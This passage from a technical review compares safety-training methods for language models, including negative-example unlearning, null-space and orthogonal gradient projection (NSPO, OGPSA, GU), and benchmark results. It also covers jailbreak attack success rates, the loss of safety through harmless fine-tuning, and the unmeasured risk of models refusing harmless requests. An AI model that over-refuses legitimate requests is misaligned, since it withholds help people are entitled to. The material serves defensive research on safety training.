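The most relevant records for a developer are harmful answers its own model has given, but few of these experiments used them. Yao et al. and Duan et al. took their harmful answers from a dataset. Zhao et al. came closer by fine-tuning a copy of each model on 110 harmful examples and having that copy write the answers. These answers imitate what a jailbreak might elicit, though the original model might phrase them differently.

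Safe Unlearning's negative examples came from another model, but they weren't unlikely under Llama. Before the penalty, answers from the same source had a perplexity of 1.71 on Llama, or an average probability of about 0.58 per token. The training therefore mostly avoided penalizing text that the model would almost never write. This may partly explain why the method worked so well with another model's answers, and incident records from a very different model might not work as well.

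*JPU* (2026) uses on-policy examples, with a buffer of jailbreaks from five attack methods. In its tests, attack success rates against Safe Unlearning ranged from 0.6% to 16%, depending on the attack, and JPU had lower rates for nearly all of the attacks. The two methods differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of on-policy examples. *SafeLLM* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also reports better protection against jailbreaks than supervised fine-tuning or DPO, but its method targets particular network components, so its advantage can't be credited to a negative loss alone.

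## Restricting the direction of safety updates

A bounded loss weakens the penalty once a harmful answer is unlikely. Until then, each update still changes parameters that the model also uses for mathematics, code and ordinary conversation. A retain loss counters this damage with further training on general data. Gradient projection is meant to prevent it by removing the part of each safety update that would affect general tasks.

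### An example with two weights

In a simple example, a layer has two weights, W = (2, 1), and outputs the inner product of W and its input. A general task produces the input (0.6, 0.8), and a harmful request produces (1, 0). Both outputs are 2. The output on the harmful request is a score for complying, which safety training should lower.

The gradient of that score with respect to W is the harmful input, (1, 0). An ordinary step of size 1 subtracts this vector from W, which lowers the score but also changes the output on the general task.

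Projection first removes the part of the gradient that lies along the general input. The inner product of the two is 0.6, so this part is 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48). Subtracting it from the gradient leaves (0.64, −0.48).

| | Weights | General output | Harmful output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (2, 1) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Ordinary step | (1, 1) | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| Projected step | (1.36, 1.48) | 2.00 | 1.36 |

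The general output does not change because the weight update is perpendicular to the general input. However, progress on safety is slower, since the harmful output falls by 0.64 instead of 1.

With many general inputs, the update must be at right angles to all of them. The updates that meet this condition form the null space of those inputs. In this example, two different general inputs would rule out every update, but a layer in a language model has thousands of input dimensions, so some updates can remain.

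### Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, apply this idea to reinforcement learning. The "alignment tax" is the general ability a model loses through safety training. Their method, NSPO, prepares the projection once, before training:

1. Run 1,000 samples of common-sense, mathematics and coding text through the original model, and collect each linear layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix K.
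2. Calculate the eigenvectors of KKᵀ. A large eigenvalue means that the samples make heavy use of that direction.
3. Discard every eigenvector with an eigenvalue above 0.0005, and put the rest in a matrix U.

During training, NSPO replaces each layer's gradient G with G·UUᵀ.

The model answers dangerous prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, and Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter safety classifier, supplies the reward for GRPO. The reward does not measure helpfulness. NSPO drops GRPO's usual KL penalty because the penalty pulls the model back towards its less safe starting point.

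The paper proves that if U contains only directions the samples never use, a projected step of any size leaves the layer's output on those samples unchanged. It also proves that, to first order, the step changes the safety loss by −η‖GU‖². This is never positive, so a small enough step can't increase the safety loss.

In practice, the eigenvalues are rarely zero, so the first guarantee holds only approximately. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (Belieni, Erthal and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions for it to be exact across a whole network. Every input to every layer must lie in the protected subspace, every trainable parameter must be a projected linear weight, and the projection must apply to the final parameter change, not just the gradient.

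The last condition matters because Adam rescales each entry of the gradient separately. On its first step, Adam would turn (0.64, −0.48) into roughly (1, −1), which would raise the general output in the example from 2 to 2.2. Weight decay, which NSPO's settings include, also moves weights in protected directions.

### Safety and capability results

The first table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave harmful responses. W-DOOR, from the previous section, combines weighted refusal training with an NPO penalty. BFPO is a preference method that trains on both safety and general data.

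| Harmful responses | Before | W-DOOR | BFPO | NSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 1.3% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.0% | 3.7% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| HarmBench | 13.8% | 0.5% | 11.3% | 0.5% |
| JailbreakBench | 3.0% | 3.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| SORRY-Bench | 41.9% | 15.0% | 34.3% | 19.5% |
| HarmfulQA | 3.3% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| ALERT | 8.6% | 3.4% | 5.8% | 0.8% |

The second table gives the same models' scores on general tasks.

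| General ability | Before | W-DOOR | BFPO | NSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 71.7% | 70.3% | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 27.7% | 18.6% | 28.0% | 27.7% |
| AlpacaEval | 94.4% | 76.0% | 95.2% | 94.3% |
| GSM8K | 81.7% | 57.9% | 83.9% | 82.0% |
| MATH | 74.8% | 37.2% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| OlympiadBench (competition problems) | 37.8% | 15.2% | 36.4% | 39.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 24.1% | 22.2% | 24.4% | 24.1% |

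NSPO barely lowered this model's scores on these tests. On Llama 3 8B, its largest loss was 2.9 points on AlpacaEval. W-DOOR halved Qwen's MATH score but lowered MMLU by only 1.5 points, so a multiple-choice test again missed most of the damage. W-DOOR did much less harm to Llama, whose MATH score fell from 27.6% to 20.1%. W-DOOR's designers had used only 400 dangerous prompts, whereas Niu and colleagues trained their baselines on all of PKU-SafeRLHF, so W-DOOR's settings may not have suited the larger dataset.

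A comparison with plain GRPO better isolates the effect of the projection. GRPO without a KL penalty made the model safe, but the model lost much of its general ability. Adding the penalty preserved that ability but left the model much less safe. NSPO did well on both safety and general ability. However, the paper gives the strength of the KL penalty as 0.1 in one place and 0.001 in another, so it is unclear how strong a baseline NSPO beat.

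None of the 14 benchmarks checks whether the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. Safety classifiers are not designed to penalize unnecessary refusals, and the protected samples came from mathematics, code and common sense. NSPO could therefore increase such refusals, as Safe Unlearning did on Llama, without affecting these scores much.

### Projecting away from reference gradients

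*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) borrows from continual learning, the study of how models can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. Its method, OGPSA, protects losses instead of layer outputs. For each ability, it calculates an ordinary prediction loss, called the reference loss, on about 200 examples. The main experiments use one dataset for helpfulness and one for truthfulness.

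The gradients of the two reference losses span a plane in parameter space. OGPSA finds perpendicular unit vectors u₁ and u₂ in that plane and subtracts the safety gradient's components along them:

g(projected) = g − (g · u₁)u₁ − (g · u₂)u₂

The update then leaves both reference losses unchanged to first order, and it reduces the safety loss faster than any other direction with this property. This constraint is much weaker than NSPO's because it removes only two directions out of billions and protects an average loss, so individual answers can still change.

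The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training on 10,000 safety examples. Higher scores are better throughout. StrongREJECT measures safety, SimpleQA measures accuracy on short factual questions, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Training | StrongREJECT | SimpleQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 3.3 | 73.5 | 64.3 |
| Supervised | 90.5 | 0.8 | 72.0 | 57.3 |
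| Supervised, projected | 87.4 | 3.6 | 73.2 | 63.0 |
| DPO | 63.6 | 1.6 | 73.4 | 63.2 |
| DPO, projected | 72.6 | 3.4 | 72.8 | 63.4 |
| Supervised, then DPO | 95.5 | 0.5 | 72.1 | 51.9 |
| Supervised, then DPO, projected | 97.1 | 3.0 | 70.6 | 64.0 |

Supervised training on safe answers uses no negative examples, but it still lowered all three general-ability scores, so penalties are not the only source of the alignment tax. Projection recovered most of the loss on IFEval and SimpleQA, but not always on MMLU.

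The paper's headline result is that the average gain for supervised training followed by DPO rose from 33.98% to 42.74%. That average combines relative changes on ten benchmarks, and about 7.5 of the 8.8 points come from SimpleQA, where the model went from answering 0.5% of questions correctly to 3.0%. The 12-point recovery on IFEval is better evidence that the method works.

Projection also made the DPO model safer. An automated jailbreak attack succeeded 24% of the time against the projected DPO model, compared with 54% against the ordinary one. The theory does not predict this improvement, because removing part of a gradient can only slow the first-order fall in the safety loss.

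Supervised training took 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes without it and 4 hours 5 minutes with general data mixed in. NSPO adds less overhead. Each step on Qwen took 102 seconds, compared with 94 for GRPO without a KL penalty and 129 for GRPO with one.

### Protection for abilities outside the sample

A projection can protect only the capabilities its samples cover. In Sun and colleagues' DPO runs, the SimpleQA score was 1.6 without projection. Protecting helpfulness alone raised it to 1.9, while protecting truthfulness alone raised it to 3.2 but lowered the IFEval score from 63.2 to 61.7. The model did well on both benchmarks only when the projection protected both helpfulness and truthfulness.

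NSPO was less sensitive to the choice of samples. Qwen scored 83.2% on GSM8K with a projection built from code alone and 82.9% with one built from mathematics. This may be because different kinds of text use many of the same input directions. If so, protecting thousands of directions in each layer would also protect abilities that weren't sampled, whereas protecting a couple of average gradients would not.

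Even broad coverage may not protect every ability. Sun and colleagues also tested an older continual-learning method that, like NSPO, protects each layer's main input directions. After supervised training, the method raised IFEval from 57.3 to 61.9 but SimpleQA only from 0.8 to 1.1.

For an agent, the samples would have to include the tool calls and long contexts of its ordinary work. Neither study tests whether mathematics problems and chat can replace them.

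### Drift over many steps

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, calculate how much a first-order guarantee leaves out. Their method, GU, projects each forgetting update away from the current gradients of a batch of retained data. With no repair term, one step of size ρ can still raise the retain loss by up to

(L/2) · ρ² · ‖projected gradient‖²

where L limits how quickly the gradient of the retain loss can change. If the gradients stay about the same size, halving ρ and taking twice as many steps halves the total. Small steps therefore help, provided that training recalculates the projection as the model moves.

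Models trained with OGPSA scored higher on SimpleQA when the researchers refreshed its reference gradients more often. With no refreshing, the final score was 1.5, no better than with ordinary DPO. It was 2.9 when they refreshed the gradients every ten steps and 3.4 when they did so every five.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, make a more general case that orthogonality is unstable. They study the reverse problem, in which later fine-tuning on a harmless task erodes a model's safety. Suppose safety depends on a small set of sensitive directions, and that the fine-tuning gradient g starts out at right angles to them. After training for a time t, the parameters have moved by approximately

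−t · g + (t²/2) · ∇g · g

The first term lies outside the sensitive directions, but the second, which describes how the gradient turns as the model moves, can point straight into them. Movement into the sensitive directions then grows with t², and the loss of safety grows with the square of that movement, or t⁴. At least early in training, doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16.

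The theorem does not cover NSPO, although the paper names it among the methods that this argument undermines. The theorem describes ordinary gradient descent that starts at right angles to the sensitive directions. NSPO projects every step, so apart from the effects of the optimizer, the model can never move along a protected direction, even if the gradient changes direction. Other directions could still become important during training. Springer and colleagues acknowledge that continuously updated projections could track such changes, and OGPSA's refreshing experiment suggests that these changes are a real problem for methods that protect gradients.

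The paper's experiments don't test the t⁴ law either, because measuring the curvature term took too much computation. They do confirm that harmless fine-tuning can erode safety. Full fine-tuning on 100 school mathematics problems raised the harmfulness score of Qwen3 1.7B from 1.24 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The paper says that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but its results include exceptions. For example, fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same problems with LoRA changed its score from 1.11 to 1.10.

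*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) adds that a conflict between gradients is sufficient but not necessary for harmless fine-tuning to break safety. If the same is true when safety updates damage general abilities, removing the conflicting part of an update would prevent only some of the damage.

### When harmful and useful tasks overlap

Projection works best when harmful requests use directions that general tasks don't. In the two-weight example, a projected step achieves 1 − c² of the ordinary reduction, where c is the cosine of the angle between the harmful and general inputs. At c = 0.6, this is 64%. If the harmful input were (0.8, 0.6), c would be 0.96 and the projected step would achieve only 8%. If the two inputs pointed the same way, the projected step would do nothing.

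Deleting files without permission takes almost the same skills as deleting them with permission, so a projection that fully protected file management might leave very little room to penalize unauthorized deletion. Sampling more general data makes this worse, because safety training can no longer use any new direction that the projection protects. Niu and colleagues reported such a trade-off when they raised the number of samples from about 500 to 2,000, although the differences were small.

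Belieni and colleagues' method has the same limit when a model has to handle several unlearning requests in sequence. It protects up to 256 new directions per layer after each request, so eight requests could use up all the directions in a layer with 2,048 inputs.

### Projection combined with a bounded penalty

Researchers have combined projection with bounded negative losses, mainly for unlearning. Zhou and colleagues added GU to NPO and SimNPO. On TOFU's 5% task with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, adding GU to SimNPO improved both forgetting and retention, and raised utility from 0.634 to 0.667. Adding it to NPO lowered utility from 0.483 to 0.433 on the same task but raised it from 0.53 to 0.58 on the 10% task.

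Bounding was still necessary with projection. On the MUSE books, gradient difference destroyed all retained knowledge with or without GU. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* cautions that orthogonality constraints reduce visible leakage but do not guarantee that the information is gone from the model's representations.

Belieni and colleagues projected updates away from the directions used by earlier forget sets. This protects past deletions but helps general abilities only indirectly. After five unlearning requests, the 3-billion-parameter model had a utility of 0.571 with NPO and projection, compared with 0.456 with NPO alone. Adding projection also made forgetting less complete, as the overlap with the answers the model was meant to forget rose from 0.21 to 0.33.

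The test closest to safety training used WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Adding GU to NPO raised MMLU accuracy from 54.2% to 55.2%, but also raised accuracy on the hazardous cybersecurity questions from 34.6% to 36.7%.

In safety training, OGPSA's DPO runs come close to combining a bounded penalty with projection, since DPO's loss has a lower bound and penalizes a rejected answer. Niu and colleagues could have combined the two, but they ran W-DOOR, which applies an NPO penalty to harmful answers, only as a baseline without projection.
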